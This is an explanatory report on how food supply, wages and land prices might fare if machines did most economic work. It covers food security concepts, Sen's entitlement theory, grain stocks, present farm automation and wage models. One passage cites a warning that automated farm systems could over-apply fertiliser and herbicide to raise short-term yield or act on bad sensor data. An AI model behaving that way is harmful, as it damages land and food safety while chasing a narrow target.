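# Food supply resilience when automated systems perform most economic production

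## How people get food and what automation could change

Food supply resilience is the ability of the farms, factories, lorries, shops and public programmes that feed a population to keep doing so through a disruption, or to recover soon after one. Researchers mostly study it for droughts, wars and port closures, but automation could also threaten it. Almost everyone eats food that strangers grew, processed and moved, and most people pay for it with wages, or with pensions and benefits partly funded by taxes on wages. If machines did most economic work, food might keep arriving, possibly at lower prices than now, but many people would have lost their usual means of paying for it. The supply would also depend on equipment whose work few people could do by hand.

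### The four parts of food security

Governments at the 1996 World Food Summit defined food security as all people, at all times, being able to get enough safe and nutritious food for an active and healthy life. *An Introduction to the Basic Concepts of Food Security*, a 2008 guide from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), splits this into four parts. Availability means enough food physically exists in a place, whether from harvests, stocks or trade. Access means people can obtain it, and *What is Food Security*, from the World Food Programme (WFP), counts buying food, growing it and receiving it as aid. Use (the agencies write "utilization") is what the body gets out of the food, which depends on cooking, care, a varied diet and who in the household eats first. Stability means the other three last, so someone who eats well today but periodically cannot get food is food insecure.

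Food security requires availability, access, utilization and stability all at once, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. FAO's *Ensuring food security* attributes the addition of access to an earlier, shorter list to famines that persisted where there was enough food.

Many people already lack access to enough food. WHO's *UN report* (2026) estimates that about 645 million people, or 7.8 percent of the world's population, were hungry in 2025. The number fell for the third year in a row. About 2.1 billion people sometimes had to compromise on the quality or quantity of what they ate.

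### A loaf of bread

*The environmental impact of fertilizer embodied in a wheat-to-bread supply chain* (Goucher, Bruce and colleagues, 2017) measured what went into one brand of 800-gram wholemeal loaf in Britain, using data from the 2014 harvest. A fertiliser plant supplies 42 grams of ammonium nitrate for each loaf, along with smaller amounts of phosphate and potassium. The farmer spreads these on 0.72 square metres of land, about the area of a desk, and harvests 688 grams of grain. This farm was high-yielding, and an average one would need more land. Electric dryers bring the grain's moisture below 15 percent so that buyers will accept it. The mill rejects about 3 percent of deliveries on quality, loses around 22 percent of the grain in extraction, and sends 520 grams of flour to the bakery.

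Milling uses about 0.07 kilowatt-hours of electricity per loaf and baking another 0.09, plus gas for the ovens. The electricity adds up to what a kettle uses in about four minutes. This small figure understates how much bread production depends on electricity, because a mill without power produces no flour even when its silos are full. The study does not cover the depots, lorries and shops that handle the bread after it leaves the bakery.

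| Stage | People | Electricity and fuel | Software | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser plant | Operators, maintenance crews | Natural gas, electricity | Process control | Plant buys gas |
| Farm | Farmer, contractors, mechanics | Diesel, power for drying | Steering and spraying, on some farms | Farmer buys fertiliser months before selling grain |
| Mill | Millers, grain testers | About 0.07 kWh a loaf | Plant control | Mill pays for grain |
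| Bakery | Line staff, engineers | About 0.09 kWh a loaf, plus gas | Line control, orders | Bakery pays for flour |
| Depot and shop | Drivers, pickers, shelf staff | Diesel, power | Stock ordering, routing | Shop pays for bread |
| Till | The shopper, perhaps a cashier | Power for the till and card network | Card and benefit systems | Shopper pays from a wage, savings or a transfer |

Automation would reduce the number of people working in the food supply chain and increase its use of software. Algorithms already regulate irrigation and supervise self-driving tractors and combine harvesters, according to researchers writing in The Conversation. Businesses at each stage would still need to be paid, and that money ultimately comes from what shoppers spend. The chain could therefore fail because a mill stops working and shops run out of bread, or because shoppers have no money and bakeries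 have no reason to bake.

People can go hungry because they can't afford food or because suppliers don't deliver it. In his 1985 lecture *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, the economist Amartya Sen called a person's buying power the "pull" and the supplier's delivery the "response", and complained that people who worry about food keep looking only at the response.

### Entitlement

Sen's larger idea in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) was entitlement, meaning the food and other goods that a person can lawfully command by using what they have. In his example, a person owns a loaf of bread because they bought it with their own money. They got the money by selling an umbrella, which they had made with their own labour from bamboo grown on land inherited from their father. The example shows the main kinds of entitlement, which are trade, production, one's own labour, and inheritance or gift. Public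 benefits add to these. Charity aside, a person starves when none of the bundles of goods they could obtain contains enough food. People can therefore starve beside full stores if they have nothing the owner will take in exchange, because the law protects the owner's claim to the food. Sen used the word "entitlement" to describe these legal claims without endorsing them.

Sen listed several gaps in the approach: it leaves out looting, deals poorly with how families divide food, and does not account for the epidemics that cause many famine deaths. It also does not explain by itself why wages fall or prices rise. It is still the right tool for studying automation because it shows what is at stake for people with no land or shares. Their labour is nearly all they have to trade, so they can go hungry while still able to work if nobody will pay them for it. They would then depend on transfer income,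 meaning money or vouchers a person receives without working.

Sen thought that transfers already kept unemployed people in rich countries from starving. He wrote that unemployment in Britain and America was then high enough to cause widespread starvation without social security, and that average wealth had little to do with preventing it. If he was right, becoming much richer through automation would not by itself protect an economy from hunger.

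### How much automation

In this report, high automation means an economy in which machines do most paid work, including farming, food processing and transport. This resembles a common definition of artificial general intelligence, such as the one in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which is systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. That definition concerns ability, but an economy becomes highly automated only when farms, mills and hauliers have bought the machines and put them to work.

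Full automation is the limiting case, in which machines can do every task a worker can, at lower cost. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) used a similar definition when it surveyed AI researchers on when machines could be built to do the job in any occupation better and more cheaply than people, excluding work where being human is essential. Both definitions concern what is feasible, so a fully automatable bakery could still employ bakers.

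*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats a job as fully automated only when machines can do all its core tasks. Suppose, for simplicity, that each job has ten core tasks and that machines master tasks independently of one another. When machines can do 95 percent of all tasks, about 40 percent of these jobs still need a person, and at 99 percent, about 10 percent do. Real tasks come in clusters, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a steady advance in what machines can do may still cause a late and rather sudden loss of jobs, and so of the wages people use to buy food.

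AI's progress has looked steady so far, at least in office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks and found broad, continuous improvement with few abrupt jumps. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in mid-2024 to over 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. The finding does not extend to physical work, such as clearing a jammed combine harvester.

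### Withstanding a shock and recovering from it

Robustness is the ability to withstand a shock without interruption, which a grain reserve or a second supplier provides. Resilience, in the narrow engineering sense, is the ability to recover quickly after an interruption. *Food System Resilience* (Zurek, Ingram and colleagues, 2022) uses the word more broadly, to cover robustness, recovery and reorientation, which means accepting different results from the food system, such as fewer bananas. The narrow sense is more useful for discussing automation because it makes it possible to describe a food system that becomes more robust but less resilient, or the reverse.

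An automated bakery should keep running through many small shocks, such as staff illness or strikes, that would close an ordinary one. But after a large failure, it might take far longer to reopen if nobody is left who has run the line by hand. Centralisation can also both help and harm resilience. Zurek and colleagues credit centralised distribution for how fast supermarkets restocked after panic buying, but they also describe the Dover Strait routes, which carry much of Britain's imported fresh food and meat, as close to a single point of failure.

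They also ask what should be resilient, and answer that results matter more to society than any particular activity. By that standard, a farm sector that operates without interruption still fails if people nearby cannot eat.

### Four threats

Automation could threaten food by four routes, and each can occur without the others.

The automated supply system could break down. The main worry is common-cause failure, in which many parts stop together because they all depend on the same thing, such as a power grid, network or piece of software. Machines can also do damage while running normally. Researchers writing in The Conversation warn of systems that over-apply fertiliser and herbicide to raise short-term yield, or that act on bad sensor data. They also recall the 2021 ransomware attack on JBS, the world's largest meatpacker, which cost 11 million dollars but affected neither shoppers' wages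 nor workers' butchering skills.

People could lose the income that buys food even while every part of the supply system works. The economist David Ricardo described such a case in a speech he wrote for Parliament in 1822 but never delivered, which Sen quotes. Ricardo argued that England might have abundant grain at prices too low to repay the farmer while people went without "for want of employment to buy it". Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes modern scenarios in which output grows more than tenfold in twenty years as wages collapse. Average pay could be a poor warning of this loss. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, total labour income and the number of jobs held by people shrink at the same rate near full automation, so those still employed may earn a decent wage while most people earn none.

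The owners of automated systems could outbid other people for land, energy and water. A worker might then keep the same job at the same pay and no longer be able to afford food. Korinek distinguishes things an automated economy can make more of, such as computers and robots, from things it cannot, such as land and raw materials, and expects that the second group may become relatively more expensive, and food with it. Something like this happened on a small scale in 2008, when food prices spiked. Zurek and colleagues list the use of cropland for biofuels among the causes, alongside poor harvests, export bans, speculation, low stocks and expensive oil. The competing demand came from fuel buyers rather than data centres, but both can take land away from food production. Sen called the extreme case of people being outbid for food a boom famine, and gave Bengal in 1943 as his example.

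Finally, people could lose the skills and equipment to feed themselves. This wouldn't cause hunger on its own, and people wouldn't notice a difference in their meals as long as the machines ran perfectly, everyone had a generous income and bread was cheap. But they would have no simpler method to fall back on if the usual one failed. A household with a sack of wheat but no mill, no fuel and no idea how to bake has availability and even access, but it can't make bread. FAO calls this condition vulnerability and notes that a person can be vulnerable to hunger without being hungry. Zurek and colleagues already count the loss of traditional skills and farming practices among the harms of present food systems.

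A country whose automated farms bring in a record harvest could still have hungry citizens if most of its workers had lost their jobs and received little in transfers. The grain would go to whoever could pay for it, perhaps buyers abroad or a fuel plant. Sen notes that food left Ethiopia's Wollo province while people starved there in 1973, and that the same happened, most strikingly, in Ireland in the 1840s. Harvest statistics would not reveal this hunger, and food prices might not either, because in a slump the hungry have no money to bid them up. To see it coming, a government would have to track employment, wages and benefit payments.

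### The opposite possibility

There is an equally serious case that automation would make food more secure, and it has an answer to each threat.

Food could become cheaper. Labour is part of the cost at every stage of producing a loaf of bread, and machines could save on materials too. Goucher and colleagues recommend matching fertiliser to the needs of each part of a field, a task suited to sensors and software. Plant breeders could also draw on a large stock of unused samples to raise yields, which would ease the competition for land. The Crop Trust's *CSIS: AI and Global Food Security* (2026) notes that the International Rice Research Institute holds more than 130,000 rice samples and that breeders have used only around five percent of them.

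Incomes need not fall, at least at first. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share of income that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. It estimates that labour's present share is above that level, so further automation would raise average wages even as labour's share fell. According to the paper, the average could hide losses in some sectors. If wages did eventually collapse, there would be far more output to share. Suppose that feeding everyone takes a tenth of today's output. If output grew tenfold and the real cost of food did not change, feeding everyone would take a hundredth of the new output. Paying for it would be a political problem, but it would be much easier to afford than it is today.

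An economy that can build machines cheaply can also afford spares, such as idle mills, extra lorries and a second control system from a different maker. Firms rarely keep such spares now because idle equipment costs money. Automated systems might also notice trouble sooner. Welsh (2026), in *AI and Global Food Security*, finds AI tools spreading through food production, logistics, markets and humanitarian relief, and Dodd, Alterman and Welsh, in *AI and Global Food Security*, describe early warning systems that aim to prevent hunger before it takes hold. Machines that can diagnose a fault and make the missing part within hours, day or night, would shorten most breakdowns, and software could teach households to bake if they have forgotten how. Both depend on the machines still having power. If a repair robot shares a bakery's grid and network, an outage that stops the bakery will also stop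 the robot.

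## Statistics on dependence, food stocks and automation today

Few people could feed themselves if deliveries stopped tomorrow, even though machines have not yet taken over most work. Good figures exist on where people live, how many farm, how far their staple foods must travel and how much grain is in store, but figures on automation are much patchier.

### Cities and farm workers

The UN's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* estimates that 45 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people live in cities, 36 percent in towns and 19 percent in the countryside. In 1950, only 20 percent lived in cities. These figures apply one definition to every country. Under national definitions, the urban share is only 58 percent, compared with 81 percent for cities and towns combined, because many governments in South and Central Asia and sub-Saharan Africa class these towns as rural. The lower figure may be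 more useful for assessing food supply, since a household in a small Indian town is more likely than one in Tokyo to have a field or a relative with one.

The world's largest city, Jakarta, has nearly 42 million people. At 1.5 kilograms of food per person per day, they need about 63,000 tonnes a day, or about 2,500 full lorries. Of the world's 12,000 cities, 81 percent have fewer than 250,000 inhabitants. A city of 200,000 needs about a dozen lorries a day. Local farmers with trailers could conceivably deliver that much in an emergency if they had the food and the diesel. They might have less land nearby than they once did, because UN DESA finds that about 60 percent of the land converted to urban use since 1970 was productive farmland.

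The International Labour Organization estimates that farming employs about a quarter of the world's workers. The share is more than half in low-income countries and about 3 percent in high-income ones. FAO's *More food, longer supply chains and new vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 841 million farm workers in 2020, down from 1 billion in 2003. Farm output grew by 62 percent between 2000 and 2024, on 2 percent less land, so each worker now feeds many more people.

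These shares are only a rough guide to who depends on whom. A wheat grower in Kansas still buys bread at the supermarket. Many farming families in poor countries eat much of what they grow, but they also buy food, especially in the months before harvest when their stocks run low. Farm jobs are only part of the work of feeding people. FAO finds that jobs and value have been moving from the farm to the middle of the food supply chain, which includes processing, transport and retail.

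### Synthetic nitrogen

Crops need nitrogen in a form their roots can absorb. Factories supply it by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas, to make ammonia. This process produced the fertiliser used for the British loaf described earlier. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil estimated around 2000 that about two-fifths of humanity depended on it for food, and later estimates are closer to half.

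Researchers reach such figures by comparing present harvests with what the same land might yield on manure, nitrogen-fixing crops such as beans, and the little nitrogen that rain brings. They then work out how many people the difference feeds. The answer depends on diet, because a population that ate less meat could feed more people from the smaller harvest. It also doesn't pick out a particular half of humanity, since almost everyone who buys food eats some factory nitrogen. (How far yields would fall without fertiliser and other industrial inputs is a matter for simulations.)

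### How far staple crops must travel

Modellers have calculated how far staple crops would have to travel if everyone ate as locally as possible. They divided the land into squares about 50 kilometres across and compared the food energy in each square's harvest with what its residents eat. Each harvest went first to the square's own residents. The model then sent any surplus through neighbouring squares to those with a shortage, along the cheapest route by ship, rail or road. The modellers ran this calculation separately for six crop types: temperate cereals such as wheat and barley, rice, maize, tropical cereals such as millet, tropical roots such as cassava, and pulses.

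Between 22 and 28 percent of people could meet their demand for temperate cereals, rice, tropical cereals or pulses from within 100 kilometres. For maize and tropical roots, the share was 11 to 16 percent. Depending on the crop, between 26 and 64 percent of people would need supplies from more than 1,000 kilometres away.

Half of humanity could get its wheat and similar cereals from within 900 kilometres, but the average distance is about 3,800 kilometres because a quarter of people would need supplies from more than 5,200 kilometres away. Most of Europe and North America could get these cereals from within 500 kilometres, while in nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa the distance could be as much as 5,000. Halving both food losses and the gap between actual and attainable yields would shorten the distances considerably in parts of Africa and Asia, but the world would still need long-distance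 trade.

These results are too pessimistic for an emergency in one respect, because they assume that people keep their present diets. Someone who normally eats rice and lives beside a maize field counts as lacking local rice. The model also excludes grain grown for animals and fuel, although hungry people could eat much of it. Those uses took about three-quarters of the maize harvest from 2006 to 2010, the years the model covers. In a looser version of the model, any of the six crops could replace any other, but most of the world still formed one huge connected supply area.

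The results are too optimistic in other respects. The model puts no limit on how much a road, railway or port can carry, and it leaves out meat, milk, fruit and vegetables. Its six crops provide over 70 percent of the food energy in Bangladesh but less than 20 percent in Belgium.

### Which countries grow enough of each food

National borders matter more than distance when governments restrict trade. *Gap between national food production and food-based dietary guidance* (Stehl, Vonderschmidt and colleagues, 2025) compares what 186 countries produced in 2020 with what their people would need for a healthy diet. The study subtracts animal feed, seed, industrial uses, waste and inedible parts from each country's production, then divides the rest by the population. It compares the result with the Livewell dietary recommendations from the conservation charity WWF, which it adjusts for the ages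 of each country's people.

Only Guyana produced enough in all seven food groups, while China and Vietnam did so in six. More than a third of countries produced enough in two or fewer, and six places, including Iraq, Yemen and Qatar, did not produce enough in any. When Stehl and colleagues repeated the exercise with the EAT-Lancet diet, another widely used set of recommendations, no country produced enough in more than five groups.

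| Food group | Countries producing enough, Livewell diet | Countries producing enough, EAT-Lancet diet |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 65% | 57% |
| Fruit | 47% | 36% |
| Legumes, nuts and seeds | 46% | 16% |
| Starchy staples | 45% | 52% |
| Dairy | 44% | 36% |
| Fish and seafood | 25% | 28% |
| Vegetables | 24% | 16% |

The figure for legumes, nuts and seeds falls from 46 to 16 percent between the two diets, with production unchanged, because EAT-Lancet recommends eating much more of them. The table therefore measures how well a country could supply a particular healthy diet, and a country could miss most of these targets without anyone starving. The row for starchy staples is the most relevant to survival, and it shows about half of countries falling short on either diet.

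Having many farmers does not guarantee that a country will meet the targets. Afghanistan is one of the six places that met none, although a large share of its people work on the land.

Stehl and colleagues find that many countries growing less than half of the vegetables they need, for example in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia, buy over half of their vegetable imports from a single country. Central America and the Caribbean depend on the United States for starchy staples. Pooling food within existing trade blocs adds an average of only 0.27 food groups per country, compared with 1.43 when pooling across the UN's much larger world regions.

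### Why self-sufficiency is different from surviving a cut-off

A country that could be self-sufficient might still go hungry if trade stopped, because changing what farmers produce takes time. Stehl and colleagues point out that a country with low output may be able to produce more, since cheap imports may have made local production unprofitable. But they regard present output as a reliable sign of how well a country could respond in the short term. Farmers can plant more potatoes next spring, but new orchards take years to bear fruit and a dairy herd cannot double in a few months.

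A country that grows enough food could also be in trouble, because its harvest may depend on imports that food statistics don't count. Guyana produces enough of all seven food groups but buys its tractors abroad. Four countries produce 79 percent of the world's potash, a basic fertiliser, and four firms account for nearly two-thirds of agrochemical sales and about half of seed sales, according to FAO. The 2026 disruption in the Strait of Hormuz raised farm costs far from the Gulf by holding up fuel and fertiliser. *Transforming the global food system for environmental sustainability and food security* (Noble, 2026) treats the disruption as a demonstration of structural fragility. A highly automated farm would also depend on chips, sensors and software updates.

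Relying on national totals also means assuming that food can move freely inside the country. A large country with a surplus of wheat in one province could have hungry people in another if its railways stopped.

Import figures can also make a country look more vulnerable than it is. A country that imports a third of its food energy looks dependent, but if much of its own grain goes to pigs and chickens, it could slaughter most of them and feed the grain to people. The diet would be dull and farmers might be ruined, but the population could survive. To judge whether a country could withstand a cut-off, a planner would need to know how many calories it could produce with the inputs on hand, how long its stocks would last, and when the next harvest was due.

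### How long the grain would last

FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) forecast on 6 November that world cereal stocks at the end of the 2026/27 season would equal 32.4 percent of a year's use, or about 118 days' supply. Rice stocks, forecast at 216.5 million tonnes, would last about 141 days. On 4 December, FAO forecast that the world would harvest 3,000 million tonnes of cereals in 2026 and that people, animals and industry would use 2,974 million tonnes in 2026/27.

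The ratio measures the grain left over when the old season ends and the new harvest comes in, so stores are much fuller just after harvest. It also counts every use of grain, not only food. For maize, barley and the other coarse grains, FAO's figures for 2025/26 are 926.7 million tonnes for animal feed and 233.6 million for food, with most of the rest going to uses such as fuel. The November forecast implies total cereal stocks of roughly 970 million tonnes, or nearly 120 kilograms per person. If people ate all of it, it would provide enough calories for about six months on a diet of grain alone.

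A country that suddenly needs to import grain cannot buy most of these stocks. The US Department of Agriculture has for years estimated that China holds about half of the world's wheat stocks and more than half of its maize. AgroSpectrum India, a farm-business magazine, reported that wheat and rice reserves had grown significantly in China and India as world stocks rose toward a 25-year high. A government that stores grain for its own citizens may refuse to sell it in a crisis. FAO put the main exporters' stocks of coarse grains in 2025/26 at 12.9 percent of their domestic use and exports combined, enough for about 47 days. The world ratio for the same grains was 23.6 percent, or about 86 days.

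Stocks can rise because trade is failing. The FAO attributes much of the increase it forecasts to wheat piling up in Russia and Ukraine, where exporters are having trouble shipping it. This grain raises the world ratio but doesn't help millers in importing countries such as Egypt.

How long a stock lasts depends on how much of the supply has stopped. Suppose a country holds 118 days' worth of grain and imports 30 percent of what it uses. If imports ended, the stock could fill the gap for 393 days (118 divided by 0.3), which in most places is long enough to bring in another harvest. The same stock would last only 118 days in a country that imports all its grain, unless it rationed. Cereal trade is only about 17 percent of world cereal use, so most countries are nearer to the first case. The exceptions include the Gulf states, which depend heavily on imports and keep their own reserves.

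Supermarkets hold much smaller stocks, typically a few days' supply of fresh food and a few weeks' supply of tins, pasta and other dry goods. They keep little more because storage costs money, fresh food spoils and lorries come every day. These stocks last that long only if customers buy at the usual rate. If customers buy five times as fast, ten days' stock will run out in two days.

Household food stocks vary widely. A farming family in Malawi may have months of maize after the harvest and none by February, while a student in a city flat may have only a packet of noodles. Germany's civil-protection agency advises people to keep enough food for ten days, but many keep less.

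A city could therefore run out of bread while its country had months of wheat, if the mills, bakeries or lorries stopped. A government could lower the risk by storing flour or ready-to-eat food near cities, though these don't keep as long as whole grain and cost more to store.

### What machines do now

Food producers have long used machines for physical work, with people deciding what the machines do. Tractors had replaced most American draught horses by the middle of the twentieth century, combine harvesters cut and thresh grain in one pass, and factories mill flour and fill tins with few workers. More recently, software has also automated some of the decisions. It steers some tractors, sets how much fertiliser to apply in each part of a field, determines whether a cow is due for milking and orders bread for shops.

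Most of the world's tractors still have a driver. Automatic steering is common on large grain farms in rich countries, where it uses satellite signals to keep rows straight while a driver watches from the cab. In 2022 the American manufacturer John Deere announced a tractor that can till a field with nobody aboard. The farmer brings it to the field, starts it from a phone and leaves. Cameras scan for obstacles, and if the software can't identify something, the tractor stops and alerts the farmer.

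Milking is more automated. The Dutch company Lely sold its first milking robot in 1992, and they are now widespread in northern Europe. A cow walks into the stall when she chooses, attracted by feed. The robot reads her tag, cleans her teats, locates them with a laser or camera, attaches the cups and records her milk yield. If she was milked too recently, the software opens the gate to let her out. The farmer no longer has to milk at five in the morning, but still treats sick animals, helps with difficult births and responds to the alarm when the robot breaks down.

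Picking fresh fruit has proved much harder to automate than harvesting grain. A combine can cut a whole wheat field because the plants ripen together and the grain is tough. A strawberry robot has to find the ripe berries behind leaves, skip the green ones and pick without bruising, fast enough to compete with a skilled picker. Some farms use such robots, but people still pick most strawberries, apples and fresh tomatoes. People also do much of the cutting in meat plants, where carcasses vary slightly in shape.

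Warehouses suit robots better because owners can design the building around the machines. In the British company Ocado's warehouses, wheeled robots drive over a grid above stacks of crates, lift out the crates needed for an order and take them to a packing station, where a person or a robotic arm packs the bags. Drivers still deliver most orders, and staff in ordinary supermarkets fill the shelves by hand.

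Ordering software is probably the most widespread form of automated decision-making in food shops. When a shopper buys a loaf, the till subtracts it from the shop's recorded stock. The software predicts the next few days' sales from past sales, the weather, holidays and special offers, then sends an order to the depot. In many chains, staff check the order only if it looks odd. They still have to correct the stock records after theft or damage, because the software won't replace missing loaves that are still listed as in stock.

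Work on the roughly 500 million farms smaller than two hectares is much less automated. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, farmers prepare the soil with hoes, weed by hand and cut the crop with simple blades. Many Asian smallholders hire a tractor or a small harvester for a few days and do the rest themselves, including planting rice seedlings by hand in some areas. A software failure at a fertiliser company would hardly affect these farmers until it delayed their next delivery, but they are much more exposed to a bad season than an insured grain farmer in Iowa.

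A machine's age affects how it fails. A tractor from the 1970s needs diesel, spare parts and a mechanic, and when one breaks down, the neighbour's keeps working. A tractor that needs satellite signals and its maker's software may stop on the same morning as thousands of others. A count of tractors does not measure this risk of common-cause failure. Drivers today can usually switch to manual steering, which would reduce the harm, but a tractor without a cab would have no such fallback.

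Official statistics cover numbers of workers and machines much better than they cover which decisions software makes, so they can misrepresent how much a business depends on automation. A bakery with thirty employees could depend completely on one ordering system, while the owner of a robotic dairy could still know how to milk by hand.

### How people would adapt

Dependence statistics describe what people do while the system works, but people would behave differently in a crisis. Animals eat 926.7 million tonnes of coarse grain each year, or about 113 kilograms for each person alive. If people ate that grain themselves, it would supply everyone with roughly 1,000 calories a day, nearly half of what an average person needs. Households could also plant gardens, share meals, eat less varied food or move in with relatives who farm, and governments could ration food. A forecast that leaves out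 these responses will overstate the number of people who would starve.

These changes might not happen in time. Farmers will not give up their feed grain without payment or an order, and somebody would have to slaughter the animals, then sort, mill and transport the grain. Gardens take weeks or months to produce food. Some responses, such as panic buying or banning exports to a neighbour with no other supplier, make matters worse.

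Farming skills are particularly hard to judge. The farm workforce fell by about 160 million, but many of those who left for the city could probably still grow maize. Their children may never have learned. A labour survey records only a person's current job, so it would miss both the skills of retired farmers who could teach their neighbours to grow potatoes and the inexperience of young tractor owners who have never steered a tractor themselves.

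Figures on present stocks and harvests also cannot show how people would adapt to losing their wages. A family without an income might sell possessions, borrow, migrate or look for other work, but it would have fewer of these options if automation had removed most other work.

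## Economic models of wages, land and food prices

A family that loses its wages can look for other work, but that work might pay very little if machines could do it too. Economists have modeled what people would earn in that situation. Their results differ, largely because the models treat land differently. The models are much more useful for finding out which assumptions lead to low wages or expensive food than for predicting when either would happen.

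### How wages could fall below subsistence

A subsistence wage is the lowest wage that buys the food and other necessities a worker needs to live. In a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argues that full automation could push wages below this level.

In a competitive market, a firm keeps hiring until one more worker would add only as much to its output as that worker costs. Wages therefore tend to equal what the last worker adds. If the tools and land stay the same, each extra worker usually adds less than the one before. A bakery with four ovens gains a lot from its fourth baker and almost nothing from its fortieth.

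Machines that can do everything a worker can would have the same effect as extra workers. Companies could build them far faster than a human population grows, and perhaps faster than other equipment. Barnett points out that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous project. For example, if the number of bakers, human and mechanical, grew much faster than the number of ovens, bakers' wages would fall.

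This version is too simple, as Barnett acknowledges, because the machines would also build ovens and invent better ones. If labour, equipment and land all doubled, output would double and wages would stay the same, as if there were a second, identical Earth. But land can't be doubled, so as machines and ovens multiply, each has less of it. Output then grows more slowly than the workforce, and wages fall. Much the same thing kept most people poor before the Industrial Revolution, when growing populations used up the gains from better farming.

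Better technology has more than made up for scarce land over the past two centuries, and Barnett thinks it could do so for many years after full automation. It can't do so forever, because productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by a number of about 130 digits, far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, land and energy will limit growth again.

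Without such machines, wages can't stay below the cost of food for long, because workers who can't afford to eat die, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. Machines don't need food, so their owners would keep adding them as long as each one earned more than its running costs, and the wage for the same work would fall towards those costs. A person needs about 2.8 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that used ten times as much energy would cost $2.80 a day to run, excluding its purchase price. In a rich country, a worker paid $2.80 a day would struggle to buy food, let alone pay rent.

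Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These figures are personal judgements rather than results calculated from equations. They take into account laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human service, and the slow growth of trust in machines as managers.

The estimates concern wages. Barnett writes, "I am not arguing that humans will starve to death after AGI," because people could live on investments, benefits or charity. But people who lost their property, for example in a revolution, could no longer support themselves by working.

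### Wages that rise before they fall

Wages might give little warning of a collapse, because automation can raise them until it is nearly complete. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks and let machines take over the simplest first. The tasks depend on one another, as baking depends on milling. When machines take over the milling, the former millers can bake, more bread gets made and each baker's work may become more valuable. But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks. The gain in output outweighs this crowding at first but not later, so wages rise and then fall.

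Wages can switch abruptly from rising to falling. In one illustration, the economy has ten times as much machine capacity as human labour. Wages climb steadily until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. They start to drop at around 83 percent and lose about 85 percent of their value. Once machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks, labour is no longer scarce and a worker earns only what an equivalent machine earns.

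Korinek and Suh also simulated four ways in which automation could unfold.

| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | They rise along with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
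| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some never | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The simulations' parameters imply that the wage starts at about 1.4 units of output and falls to 0.5 once labour is no longer scarce, a drop of nearly two-thirds. That would ruin many households in rich countries, but they could still buy food, so a "collapse" in wages doesn't necessarily mean hunger.

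Wages do worse in Korinek and Suh's model when it includes a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that earns a tenth of all income. They then peak after about 10 years, even in the business-as-usual scenario. After 25 years labour is no longer scarce, although people can still do some tasks that machines can't. In the long run, the wage falls to 0.14 units, compared with 0.5 without the fixed resource.

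Rich economies still appear to be on the rising side of the hump, where more automation raises wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that each 1 percent reduction in labour's share of American income raises average wages by about 2.4 percent, and that the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth from 1954 to 2019. These estimates are a poor guide to wages under full automation, because wages would be zero if labour's share of income were zero.

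Near full automation, machines keep reducing the number of tasks that need people, while technology makes people more productive at the tasks that are left. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, total labour income can be sustained only if this productivity rises fast enough to offset the loss of tasks.

### The disagreement over land

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds a much better outcome for workers. In this model, computers can do any job, but computing power is limited, so a computer that manages a greenhouse can't design drugs at the same time. A person who manages the greenhouse frees the computer for other work and earns the value of the computing power saved. Wages eventually stop growing while output keeps rising, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. But the total paid in wages never falls below its level before AGI.

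Restrepo reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as they did before. If the wider economy paid them less than they could make there, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses its workers efficiently.

But the zone would need farmland. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production also relies on other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the automated economy for them. Workers who wanted to farm by traditional methods might have to match the rents paid by data centres and solar farms. Restrepo expects AGI to ease such shortages by expanding the supply of land and energy, and shows that the combined income from wages and land would rise even if it didn't. This is less reassuring for farmers who rent their land than for those who own it.

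Some workers could also earn less while total wages rise. Wages change gradually if a shortage of computing power limits automation. If computing power is plentiful and automation is limited by know-how, each breakthrough can cut the pay of a whole trade at once. Sudden pay cuts are more dangerous for food security, because a family with two weeks' savings has no time to retrain.

Restrepo lists feeding people among the "bottleneck" tasks that a growing economy can't do without, and expects machines to take part in all such tasks eventually. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) replies that if computing power stopped growing, people would keep essential physical jobs so complex that automating them would take more computing power than the world has. Fruit picking might conceivably be one of these jobs, but computing power shows no sign of levelling off.

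### A worked example

A small model shows how much land matters. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real economy:

Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (human and machine), K is equipment and buildings, and W is land. The exponents are also shares of income, so labour earns 60 percent, equipment 30 percent and land 10 percent. The wage is 0.6 × Y/L, and the rent on a unit of land is 0.1 × Y/W.

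Suppose full automation multiplies labour and equipment by 100 while the amount of land stays the same. Output rises by a factor of 100^0.9, or about 63. There are 100 times as many workers, so the wage falls to about 63 percent of its old level. Land rent rises about 63-fold. A day's wage therefore rents one hundredth as much land as before.

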